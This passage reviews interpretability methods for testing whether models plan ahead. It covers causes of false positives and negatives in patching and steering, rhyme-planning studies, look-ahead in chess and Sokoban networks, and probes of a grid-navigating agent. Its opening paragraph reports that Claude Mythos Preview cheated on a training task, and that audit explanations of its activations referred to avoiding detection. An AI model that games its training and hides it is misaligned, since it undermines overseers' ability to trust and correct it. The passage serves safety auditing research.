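Anthropic has also used its sentence-writing method in safety audits before releasing models. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the method's explanations referred to ways of avoiding detection. A plan to conceal cheating would matter far more than a planned rhyme, but these explanations are closer to a probe's reading than to the "mouse" experiment. To show that the model was following such a plan, researchers would have to change the content about avoiding detection early on and find that the later steps of the concealment changed too.

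## Ruling out false positives and false negatives

Interventions give stronger evidence than probes, but they can mislead in both directions. In a false positive, the experimenter changes an activation and the rhyme changes too, although the model had no plan there. In a false negative, the model had a plan, but the experiment misses it. These are the main causes:

| Problem | Usual error | Remedy |
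| --- | --- | --- |
| The new activation is outside the normal range | False positive | Copy whole activations from real runs, and check later layers for abnormal activity |
| A patch along one direction wakes a dormant pathway | False positive | Compare it with patching the whole activation |
| Other components compensate | False negative | Change the backups at the same time |
| Steering garbles the text | Either | Try many strengths and score coherence |
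| The experimenter reports only the best layer | False positive | Choose the layer on some prompts and test it on others |
| Many samples come from few prompts | Too much confidence either way | Treat each pair of prompts as one observation |
| The method doesn't work in this model | False negative | Find an intervention that does work |

### Activations outside the normal range

An intervention is most informative about a model's ordinary behaviour if the model could have produced the altered activation itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily interventions violate this condition. Suppose the normal activations fill a circle of radius 1, and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Replacing the second number of (1, 0) with that of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from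 the centre. They measured shifts away from the normal distribution with three common methods, including mean-difference patching and sparse autoencoders. They also note that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied features by as much as 15 in some of their experiments.

A shift is harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute. For example, if $Wv = 0$ for the next weight matrix $W$, adding $v$ to the activation $h$ doesn't change the result, because $W(h+v) = Wh$. Grant and colleagues call a shift pernicious if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Such a shift could change the rhyme through a mechanism unrelated to how the model usually rhymes.

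Copying a whole activation from a real run avoids part of this problem because the model has produced that vector before, though in response to different text.

### Waking a dormant pathway

Some experimenters patch only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a three-number network to show how this can succeed for the wrong reason. To apply it to rhyme, let $x$ be $+1$ for "fright" and $-1$ for "fear", and let a positive $y$ produce "night":

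$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

Nothing uses $h_1$, and $h_2$ is always zero in ordinary text, so $h_3$ determines the rhyme. Patching along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives the third row of the table:

| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $y$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Fright" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Fear" | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| "Fright", patched along the direction | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
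| "Fright", with only $h_2$ patched | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The rhyme switches even though $h_3$ still represents "fright". The two runs differ in the unused number, and the patch turns part of that difference into a change in the dormant number.

Makelov and colleagues suggest two checks. One is to drop the part of the direction that can't affect the output and patch again. Here only $h_2$ remains, which is the same in both runs, so the effect disappears. The other is to compare how much ordinary examples vary along the two parts.

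In a reply, Wu and colleagues argued that effects produced through a pathway that ordinary text never activates could be evidence of real causal structure in the model. But such a pathway can't be how the model plans an ordinary rhyme.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose using a patch of the whole activation as a yardstick. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base activations, and $w$ the gradient of the score. For small changes, patching along a direction $d$ of length 1 has the effect

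$$e(d) = (w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta)$$

If perpendicular directions that span the space are patched separately, their effects add up to $w^\top \Delta$, the effect of patching the whole activation. Patching one direction can therefore move the output further than patching the whole activation only if the remaining directions together move it the opposite way. In the three-number network, patching the most effective direction moves the output 2.08 times as far as patching all three numbers.

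Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that patching along it makes the model give the source run's answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz examined 4,630 combinations of layer and text region where patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect. Patching along DAS directions still had a significant positive effect at 4,300 of them, though most of these effects were small. They advise against treating such an effect as evidence that the model uses that location.

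Differences of means did much better. Over most of the tasks, their total effect was 0.88 times that of patching the whole activation. This is reassuring for the couplet studies, which mostly steer with differences of means, although these tests replaced the activation's component along the direction instead of adding a vector.

### Testing for hidden pathways

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion weights, so they knew which successful interventions depended on those pathways. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary prompt in the study. In a task where the model chose between "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of the successful interventions found by distributed alignment search (DAS) relied mainly on pathways that drove individual neurons outside their normal range.

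Distance to the nearest normal activation did not reveal which successes depended on a planted pathway. Its AUROC on this task was 0.21 to 0.46, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so these successes tended to be closer to normal activations than the genuine ones were.

Liu and Chen's own test looks at later layers. It repeats the intervention but limits every later MLP neuron to its range in ordinary runs with the same answer. If $m$ is the logit difference after the intervention and $m_c$ is its value with these limits, the score is

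$$\frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(m)(m - m_c)\big)}{\text{median } |m| \text{ in ordinary runs}}$$

Suppose that limiting neurons to their normal range reduces a logit difference from 6 to 1, and that the median difference in ordinary runs is 4. The score is the reduction divided by that median, or 5/4 = 1.25, which means abnormal activity contributed more than the entire logit difference of a typical run. This test detected the pathways well when individual neurons left their normal range, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00. It was much less reliable when only the combination of neurons was unusual.

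In the unmodified models, no successful patch of a whole activation scored above 1, and at most 0.8% of other standard interventions did. DAS was less reliable when Liu and Chen prevented it from using the directions that normally matter most. With this restriction, about 30% of its successes on a verb agreement task in Qwen2.5-7B scored above 1.

These results only indirectly support whole-activation patching on couplets. The tasks involved a choice between two words, and a score above 1 detected at most 2.6% of the successes that depended on unusual combinations of neurons.

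### Backups that hide an effect

Removing a component can have little effect because others take over, as when Wang and colleagues disabled the name mover heads. Researchers can avoid this false negative by removing the backups too. Maar and colleagues had to block attention to both the last word and the line break before Gemma3 27B stopped rhyming well. Testing each position separately would have suggested that neither mattered.

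When Tanyel and Ayvaz patch a whole activation, they also check for effects that depend on a second region of the text. They patch the two regions together and count the extra effect if it is larger than the effect of patching the first region alone. This method would still miss an effect that takes three or more regions to produce.

The blocking experiment also suggests that Gemma-3-27B can use the rhyme information its line break normally holds, because the model rhymed with attention to the last word blocked and no activation inserted. This helps with a doubt Ma and Rui raise about their own result, that the rhyme at the line break might influence the text only when a patch inserts a new one.

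Compensation can also exaggerate an effect. Liu and Chen warn that later layers may react to the limits placed on neurons, which could make an answer seem to depend more on abnormal activity than it did.

### Steering too weakly or too strongly

Steering that is too weak or too strong can make a test miss a plan, but strong steering can also produce false positives. For example, a line that degenerates into "night night night" ends in the intended rhyme, so a rhyme check that uses a pronouncing dictionary will count it as a success.

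A steering strength that works in one experiment may be useless in another. In two of the three models that Fan and colleagues steered, probe vectors needed about 20 times the strength of difference-of-means vectors. In the third, Llama-3.2-3B, the useful strengths for probe vectors were less than a twentieth of those in the other two. Fan and colleagues also excluded prompts that already produced the target concept without steering. The equivalent in a couplet experiment is to measure how often the new rhyme appears without steering.

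Strong steering may also activate hidden pathways. Liu and Chen trained DAS directions on the original models, then planted hidden pathways in them and applied the directions at 0.2 to 4 times normal strength. On the pronoun task, 31% to 77% of the successes relied mainly on pathways that drove neurons outside their normal range.

### Random, shuffled and unrelated controls

To test whether a steering effect is just general disruption, the experimenter can add a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. This is a weak control because most random vectors have only a small component along the directions that matter for rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, which has 5,376 numbers per activation, the cosine between a random direction and any given direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{5376} \approx 0.014$.

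Shuffling the labels gives a more demanding control. The experimenter pools the lines ending in "-ick" and "-ain", assigns the labels at random, and computes a difference of means as before. The resulting vector reflects how real lines vary but has no systematic connection to the rhyme. It will usually be shorter than the real vector, so the experimenter rescales it to the same length. If the real vector were no better than the shuffled ones, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of outperforming all 99 of them.

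For patching, an activation from an unrelated sentence, like the one Ma and Rui used, serves the same purpose. A source with a third rhyme is also useful, because patching from it should produce that rhyme and not the other two.

### Choosing the best layer

Suppose a patch has no effect, and the source rhyme appears in 2% of lines by chance. With 100 lines per layer, any one layer has about a 1.5% chance of showing six or more such rhymes. Across the 62 layers of Gemma-3-27B, the chance that at least one does is

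$$1 - (1 - 0.0155)^{62} \approx 0.62$$

A peak of 6% at one layer is no evidence of a planning site. Ma and Rui's peak of 63% is far too high to explain the same way.

Selecting the best layer matters more when differences are small. An earlier study of a sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4B reported a score of 109.8% at the best layer, on a scale where patching the whole activation at every position scores exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code and got 114.7%, with an interval of 85% to 137% after allowing for the choice of layer. The interval includes 100%, so the direction's apparent advantage could easily be luck.

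The simplest remedy is to choose the layer, position and strength on one set of prompts and report the result on another.

### Counting pairs instead of lines

Ma and Rui calculated their 63% from 100 lines, which came from only five pairs of prompts. The rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. For example, the five rates could have been 40%, 55%, 60%, 70% and 90%.

If the 100 lines were independent, the standard error would be

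$$\sqrt{\frac{0.63 \times 0.37}{100}} \approx 4.8 \text{ percentage points}$$

and the 95% interval would run from about 54% to 72%. Treating each pair as one observation gives a standard deviation of 18.6 points and a standard error of $18.6/\sqrt{5} \approx 8.3$. The 100 lines are then worth only about 34 independent ones.

Ma and Rui used a bootstrap, which draws five pairs with replacement, averages their rates, and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages ran from 48% to 78%, and the example rates give nearly the same interval. But five pairs allow only 126 different combinations, and a bootstrap interval based on so few tends to be too narrow. A *t*-interval on the example rates is wider, from 40% to 86%, but still far from zero, so the main finding holds.

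In this example, even sampling unlimited lines from the same pairs would only reduce the standard error from 8.3 to about 7.0 points. Spreading the same 100 lines over 20 pairs would reduce it to about 5.7.

A bootstrap interval doesn't show the uncertainty in a result when every observation is zero. In Gemma-3-12B, patching the line break never produced the source rhyme in the five pairs tested, so the interval for the best layer runs from 0% to 0%. But if a share $q$ of all possible pairs would respond to the patch, the chance that none of the five does is $(1-q)^5$. This stays above 5% until $q$ reaches about 45%, so five failures are compatible with an effect in a large minority of pairs.

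### What a null result can show

A null result means little unless the experimenter has shown that the method can detect an effect in that model. Suppose a plan at the line break is as likely as not before the test, and the test never gives a false positive. If it detects 90% of plans, a null result lowers the probability of a plan to

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 1} \approx 9\%$$

If it detects only 20%, the probability is still $0.8/1.8 \approx 44\%$.

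Ma and Rui's patches at the last word are a partial check, which the smallest Qwen3 model failed and Qwen3-32B passed. Passing shows that the prompts, code and scoring were adequate, but not that the patch would have detected a plan at the line break. The success in Gemma-3-27B is some evidence that it would have, though from a different model.

A stricter check would be to train a plan into a model, much as Liu and Chen planted pathways. For example, an experimenter could fine-tune a copy of Qwen3-32B while preventing the second line from attending to the last word of the first. If the copy learned to rhyme using information stored at the line break, patching the activations there should detect the plan.

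### Why the couplet studies disagree

Maar and colleagues find planning in every model they test, from 1 billion weights upwards. Hanna and Ameisen find little backward planning in couplets from models with up to 14 billion, and Ma and Rui find a planning site at the line break in only one model. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what they tested:

| Study | Models | Where it intervened | Test of the words before the rhyme |
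| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models from four families | The last word or the line break, whichever worked better | Refill the last word without the first line or steering |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Five Qwen3 models | Rhyme features at the end of the first line | Refill the last word with the first line and steering in place |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models from three families | The last word and the line break, separately | None |

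The studies agree where they overlap most directly. Both Maar and colleagues and Ma and Rui could change the rhyme by intervening at the line break in Gemma3 27B but not in Qwen3 32B. Ma and Rui found this effect in only one model partly because they didn't test Gemma2 9B, where steering at the line break also works. Hanna and Ameisen didn't test this position in the same way, because their prompt included the first line in a request to write the next one, so there was no ordinary line break between the two.

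The claim that all models plan depends heavily on interventions at the last word of the first line, such as "wing", and these interventions may amount to editing the prompt. Maar and colleagues considered a narrow version of this objection, in which rhyming words share a final token and steering merely replaces it. But 51% to 72% of their rhyming words are single tokens, depending on the model family, and results were similar when they used only first lines ending in such words. This rules out the shared-token explanation, but steering could still make the model treat one whole word as another.

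An experimenter could separate these explanations by changing when the steered activation is available. The software stores the keys and values at "wing", so the experimenter could switch between the original and steered versions partway through the second line. If the rhyme changes just as often when the model has the steered version only for the last word, the model can pick up the new sound at the end. If the new rhyme still becomes more likely when the model has the steered version only for the earlier words, something from those words must have carried the rhyme forward.

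The interventions also differed in strength. Hanna and Ameisen selected rhyme features with a rule that, by their own assessment, found only a moderate share of them. Their steering therefore probably left some of the original rhyme information in place, which may help explain why it was less effective than Maar and colleagues' steering.

The two tests of backward planning can disagree even about the same line. Suppose the words of a steered line add 1.5 to the log-odds of the new rhyme. The effect on its probability depends on everything else that influences the choice:

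| Condition | Log-odds from everything else | Words from the original line | Words from the steered line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No first line or steering | −3 | 5% | 18% |
| First line and moderately effective steering | 0 | 50% | 82% |
| First line and very effective steering | 3 | 95% | 99% |

Maar and colleagues' test corresponds to the first row, where a modest tendency in the words is easy to see. Hanna and Ameisen's test resembles one of the other rows. It could have missed this tendency if steering was very effective for some couplets and failed for the rest, but should have detected it if steering was moderately effective for most of them. Their result is therefore decent evidence against strong backward planning in Qwen3, but not against slight backward planning.

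The words Qwen3 writes before a rhyme probably make that rhyme slightly more likely, but the effect is too weak to make much difference while the model can still attend to the first line. To check this, an experimenter could take original and steered lines from one Qwen3 model and regenerate the last word under three conditions: with the first line and steering, with the first line alone, and with neither. If the words in the steered lines favour the new rhyme only in the last condition, the two studies are compatible.

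## Game-playing networks where look-ahead can be verified

Look-ahead is easier to verify in chess puzzles and box-pushing games than in couplets. Disputes over couplets are hard to settle partly because nobody knows in advance what a plan for a line of verse should contain, whereas a chess puzzle has one best sequence of moves. An experimenter can therefore check whether a network's activations contain those moves and whether changing those activations changes its play. This makes games useful as positive controls, meaning cases where a working method should detect look-ahead. If a method misses look-ahead in a network that has it, it isn't ready to be used on open text.

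The blog post *visualizing neural network planning* describes a method for decoding the future states a network considers. It assumes that the network represents these states in the same format as its input, so that a decoder trained on the current state can read them. As a control, the researchers trained networks to predict how many cells would be alive after a few steps of the Game of Life, a grid simulation with simple rules. The decoded intermediate states matched the true ones well, with average correlations of 0.73 to 0.93. On an AlphaZero chess network, however, the decoder didn't consistently produce valid moves. Either that network doesn't search or the method failed to detect the search. The Game of Life was probably too easy a control, because predicting the next state of a grid involves no choice between actions.

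### A future move inside a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading neural chess engine. Leela normally combines a network with a separate search program, but they used only the network, so any look-ahead had to happen in a single pass. The network is a 15-layer transformer with 109 million weights. It treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token, and each square can attend to all the others.

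The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line for both players. They discarded any puzzle where a much smaller network gave one of the solver's moves a probability above 10%, since simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve it. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at least 50%, because otherwise Leela might be looking ahead along some other line. The opponent's reply also had to be easy to predict. These filters left about 22,500 puzzles.

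In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about the rook move. Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela would store this information at the h4 square.

They tested this with activation patching. They altered the board slightly, for instance by adding a pawn, in a way that made Leela reject the winning move but barely affected the smaller network. They then copied one square's activation at one layer from Leela's run on the altered board into its run on the original.

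In layer 10, patching the future square (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the winning move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the present move's destination, averaged only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. In the last few layers, patching the present move's destination (g6) had the largest effect. The influence therefore passes from h4 to g6, much as it passes from the last word to the line break in Gemma-3-27B.

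An attention head in layer 12 helps move information from the future square to the present square. When Jenner and colleagues set to zero the one attention weight that carries this information, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads attend along the legal moves of one type of piece. When the future move was a rook move, the researchers stopped the heads for rooks from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land, except to the square it came from. Leela could still represent the move but had trouble using its consequences. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

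Finally, they trained a probe to find the future square $t_3$ from the present move's square $t_1$:

$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\big(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\big)$$

The trained matrices $U$ and $V$ work like the keys and queries of an attention head. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. A random network is an easy baseline to beat, but the choice of puzzles makes up for some of this, because the smaller network gave the future move a probability of at most 10% even when given the position from which the player makes that move.

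Leela shows only the backward half of planning, in which information about a later move shapes the present one. It doesn't carry this representation forward to produce the rook move, because it starts afresh from the new board on every turn. The patches also made Leela rate the winning line as bad, rather than substituting a different future move.

The results may depend heavily on sacrifices like the knight on g6. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent replies by moving to the square the solver just moved to, compared with 47% of the original collection. The effects were weaker in the other selected puzzles.

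### Whether Leela compares several lines

In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner distinguishes look-ahead, which follows one line of moves, from search, which compares several. A reader replied that Leela might not be looking ahead at all, only recognising patterns that span several moves. For example, it might have learned that a knight move to g6 is often strong when the enemy king is on h8, the king's escape square is covered, and a rook can reach the h-file.

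Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found some evidence that the network doesn't simply store memorised patterns. Patching also showed effects from the fifth move in the line and, more weakly, the seventh (counting both players' moves). The same head in layer 12 helped with these later moves, and its role depended more on which moves landed on the same square than on how far ahead they were. Reusing one mechanism looks more like a general procedure, though Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

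Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good first moves that Leela rated about equally. Disrupting the future square of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. Leela therefore represents more than one line, but it may not compare them, because the move probabilities add up to one and weakening either move tends to make the other more likely.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used sparse features to trace the computation in a newer Leela network and found that the pathways for different candidate moves run largely in parallel. In one position, the network assigned a probability of only 28.8% to a queen move that was immediate checkmate, and 35.8% to a pawn capture. The researchers traced this to features that put too much weight on defending around another pawn.

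Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the logit lens to read Leela's preferred move after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles with this kind of failure, where a middle layer preferred the right move but the final output did not. Jenner's tests gave similar results on these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects, and the probe still found the future move up to 79% of the time.

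The late layers seem to override the solution because they favour safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues steered layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering led Leela to solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved, a net gain of 390. Tests for planning can therefore produce false negatives, because a network can represent a good plan that influences the output too weakly to determine the move.

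### Reading and rewriting a plan in Sokoban

In the game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around walls and onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by trial and error, without a simulator for trying out moves in advance. Its network has three layers, each with a vector of 32 numbers for every square. Before each move, the network makes three passes through these layers, called ticks.

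Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them. To look for plans, they asked two questions about every square:

- From which direction will the agent next step onto it?
- In which direction will the agent next push a box off it?

The answer is up, down, left, right or never, and the researchers took it from the agent's later actions. Their linear probe, which used only the 32 numbers at the square, did far better than a probe on the visible board. However, that baseline was given at most a 3×3 patch, which is too little to work out most routes. Drawn as arrows on the board, the decoded answers formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

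To show how a plan forms, the agent was made to wait for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation in each. The probe's scores rose over these ticks, so the decoded plan came closer to what the agent later did, though this alone doesn't show that the plan improved. The agent also solved more levels when it had time to wait, and this benefit appeared in training at about the point when the probes began to read its plans well. In individual levels, the arrows in the decoded plan extended forward from boxes and backward from targets, and the agent dropped a route that turned out to be blocked.

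The researchers then wrote a worse plan into the activations. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probe's direction for an answer $k$ to the activation at a square:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

They added "never" along the short route and one arrow at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route. The control used directions from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

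| Layer | Agent's route | Control | Box's route | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The arrow covered only the start of the long route, so the agent worked out the rest itself. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan changed to match. This reaches the level of forward and backward planning, since one change redirected both the route and the steps along it. But the researchers added "never" at every step, so the experiment doesn't show how long a plan would last if they wrote it in only once.

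### How the network builds its route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a similar Sokoban network. They could read the plan without a probe. Each layer has 32 channels, one for each number in a square's vector, and many channels represent a single direction. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box there will move right. Some channels hold moves more than ten steps ahead. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, these channels store the later move until the earlier one is over.

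The researchers labelled 59 of the 96 channels as carrying parts of a path. When they cleared the information these channels had stored from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, and clearing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels cleared doesn't explain the difference.

Taufeeque and colleagues also compared the channels with probes for changing the agent's next move. Altering the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, against 82.5% for a box probe. For the agent's own movement, altering the channels worked 53.2% of the time, against 20.7% for a probe. They argue that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The channels for the agent's movement matter only when it isn't pushing a box. That may be why Bush's interventions on the agent's route worked so well,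 since in those levels the agent first had to walk to the boxes.

The network's weights build a route in a few stages:

1. Boxes, targets and the agent activate path channels in nearby squares.
2. Other weights extend each path one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. Where two directions compete at a square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

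In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but within about two steps only one remained active. When the researchers removed the connections through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

This agent comes closer than Leela to the top rung. It holds alternative routes, and a predicted obstacle can change which one it follows, so it evaluates consequences in at least a simple way. But it doesn't seem to calculate how long each route is. It usually takes the shorter route because that one connects first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take a longer one. The evidence that it revises plans when the board changes unexpectedly comes mostly from individual examples.

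### Block-stacking as a bridge to text

In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for similar plans in language models. They used Blocksworld, a task in which the model moves coloured blocks one at a time to turn one set of piles into another. They fine-tuned two models with 7 billion weights, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B, which then solved 61% and 63% of the hardest problems (six blocks and six steps). The prompt described the starting and target piles, and the model filled in the missing word in lines such as "step 1: pick-up". Their analysis used 400 problems that the models had solved.

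A linear probe at step 1 in Llama predicted the answer for step 6 with an accuracy of 0.51, and did better on nearer steps. But the test set had only 80 problems, which gives a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and 0.51 was the best score among several probes. There was also no text-only baseline, which matters because the last step of an optimal plan puts a block where the goal requires it, so a probe could narrow down the answer from the goal in the prompt.

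In their causal test, Men and colleagues blocked attention to the colours in all the earlier written steps, then restored it for one step. Restoring step 2 raised the probability of the right answer at step 6 by 0.24. They conclude that the model isn't greedy, meaning that it prepares for more than the next step. But a greedy model would also need the earlier steps, because the right move depends on which blocks have already moved. The experiment never altered the decoded answer for step 6, so the evidence reaches only the lowest rung, where future content is decodable.

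A stronger test would change that answer at step 1 and check whether steps 2 to 5 lead to the new answer. Pochinkov and colleagues noted in 2025 that work on patching and representation engineering had produced suitable tools but had not directly addressed longer-term planning.

### What does not carry over to language models

In a board game, the experimenter knows where to look and what to look for. Jenner and colleagues could patch the activations at h4 because the rook was going to land there, and Bush and colleagues needed only five possible answers for each square. If a coding agent intends to fix a bug and then run the tests, no particular token has to hold that intention, and there is no short list of possible plans. Blocksworld makes text more like a board by limiting each answer to a few words at a known place.

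Using a weaker model to choose inputs should transfer more easily, and Jenner's post suggests doing this outside chess. An experimenter could keep the prompts where a large language model succeeds and a smaller one fails, then look for small edits that change the large model's answer but not the smaller one's.

The Sokoban agent also has a computational advantage over an ordinary language model, which makes only one pass through its layers per token. The agent applies the same layers repeatedly and keeps its internal state between moves, so it can extend or erase a route in place.

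One pass can still be enough for several steps of look-ahead, as it is in Leela. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes how a transformer with $k$ layers can look $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead in a graph, or 9 steps with six layers and 17 with seven. Trained language models fall far short of this. Qwen3-32B, for example, looked five steps ahead on the star-graph puzzle.

*Thinking into the Future* (2026) trained transformers to take several latent steps before choosing a token, which raised accuracy on 9×9 Sudoku from 15% to 35%. The best positive control therefore depends on the model under study. Leela is closer to an ordinary language model, while the Sokoban agent better suits a model that runs activations through the same layers more than once.

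## Probing and steering agents that act over many steps

Text-based grids have some of the advantages of board games for testing language models, because researchers can use software to work out the best moves from every position and compare them with what the model represents and does. Three studies from 2026 used such grids to test GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI that can reason in writing before each move. They found that the model holds much useful information about its task, but that this information often doesn't determine its moves.

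### Decoding a map and a route

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues gave the model fully visible grids of 7×7 to 15×15 cells, with varying numbers of walls, and had it choose one move at a time. The share of its moves that were on a shortest path to the goal fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

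The researchers took activations at the last three tokens before the model began to reason, combined them with the coordinates of one cell, and trained probes to predict what that cell contained. A probe with one hidden layer correctly identified the contents of 75.7% of cells on 11×11 grids. On average it placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions, but it was much worse at finding walls.

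A linear probe labeled only 39.1% of cells correctly, but it could not have done this task however the model encoded the map. It adds a contribution from the activation to one from the cell's coordinates, so changing the activation shifts every cell's "goal" score by the same amount and can't change which cell scores highest. The low accuracy is therefore not evidence for Arghal and colleagues' conclusion that the model encodes the map non-linearly.

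Of the model's moves, 82.5% were optimal on the decoded map and 86.9% were optimal on the real grid, so the decoded map explains the behaviour no better than the prompt does. Among the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. Some of these matches would occur by chance, since two of the four possible moves often shorten the path on an open grid.

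To look for a route, the researchers trained a small transformer to predict the agent's next ten moves from the same three activations. It predicted all ten at once, so it couldn't use its guess for one move to help with the next. The table shows how often the best decoder got an unbroken run of moves right from the start:

| Moves that must all be right | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
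| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 7.3% | Lower | 0.1% |
| 6 | 5.0% | Lower | 0.02% |
| 7 | 3.8% | Lower | 0.006% |

The activations after reasoning gave better predictions for runs of up to four moves, but those from before reasoning were better for runs of five or more. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning replaces a broad representation of the route with a narrower one of the next move. The accuracy of the decoded map also fell after reasoning, from about 75% to 60%.

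Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat here. The figures from before reasoning imply that once the decoder had the first move right, it got each further move right about 65% of the time, and always continuing in the same direction might do nearly as well on an open grid. The crossover is also based on few cases, since 7.3% is at most 22 of the 300 test trajectories. To check that the decoder wasn't solving the maze itself, the researchers made it larger, which didn't consistently improve its results. That is some reassurance, but a larger decoder may have overfitted with only 3,000 training trajectories.

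A more basic limit on these decoded routes is that each prompt contains only the current grid, so the model works out its fifth move without access to the activations from which the decoder predicted it. As with Leela, a representation of later moves could shape the present move, but the model can't carry it forward to produce the later ones. Working from the grid each time also explains how moves can be readable several steps ahead even though each follows its own stretch of written reasoning, since the grid largely determines where a competent agent will go, whatever words it uses. The reasoning tokens themselves are harder to predict, and with Tele-Lens, Xu and colleagues could do so well only about two tokens ahead.

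Patching didn't show that the decoded content affected the moves. The replacement activations came from a source run on a grid with the agent or the goal in a different place, chosen so that no move was optimal in both grids. Replacing the activations at any one of three layers never changed the move in 456 runs. Replacing them at every layer did change it, whether at the grid's own tokens or at the token just before the move. Neither result is evidence of a plan, because replacing every layer at the grid tokens is close to editing the prompt, and replacing every layer just before the move copies a choice already made in the source run.

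### Keys that open nothing

Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model could pursue a subgoal, using grids where it had to fetch a key to get through a locked door. It succeeded every time, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. So the model can order two goals correctly, at least when the prompt explains that the door needs the key.

The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time.

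An agent that chose subgoals by working out their consequences would have no reason to detour for this key. The researchers suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. That association may also partly explain the perfect score with the door, so a test of subgoals needs a version in which the subgoal is useless.

### Measuring the gap between beliefs and actions

An agent can make a wrong move because it has the wrong idea of the situation, has odd preferences, or fails to act on good information. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They recorded 200 trajectories of GPT-OSS-20B, with 3,194 decisions in total, on a single 9×9 grid with a key and a door.

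Probes supplied the model's belief $q$, a probability for each possible state (where the agent is, whether it has the key, and whether the door is open). The value $g$ of each state came from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for values that would explain the choices an agent makes. If $T(s,a)$ is the state that results from taking action $a$ in state $s$, the belief-action gap is

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

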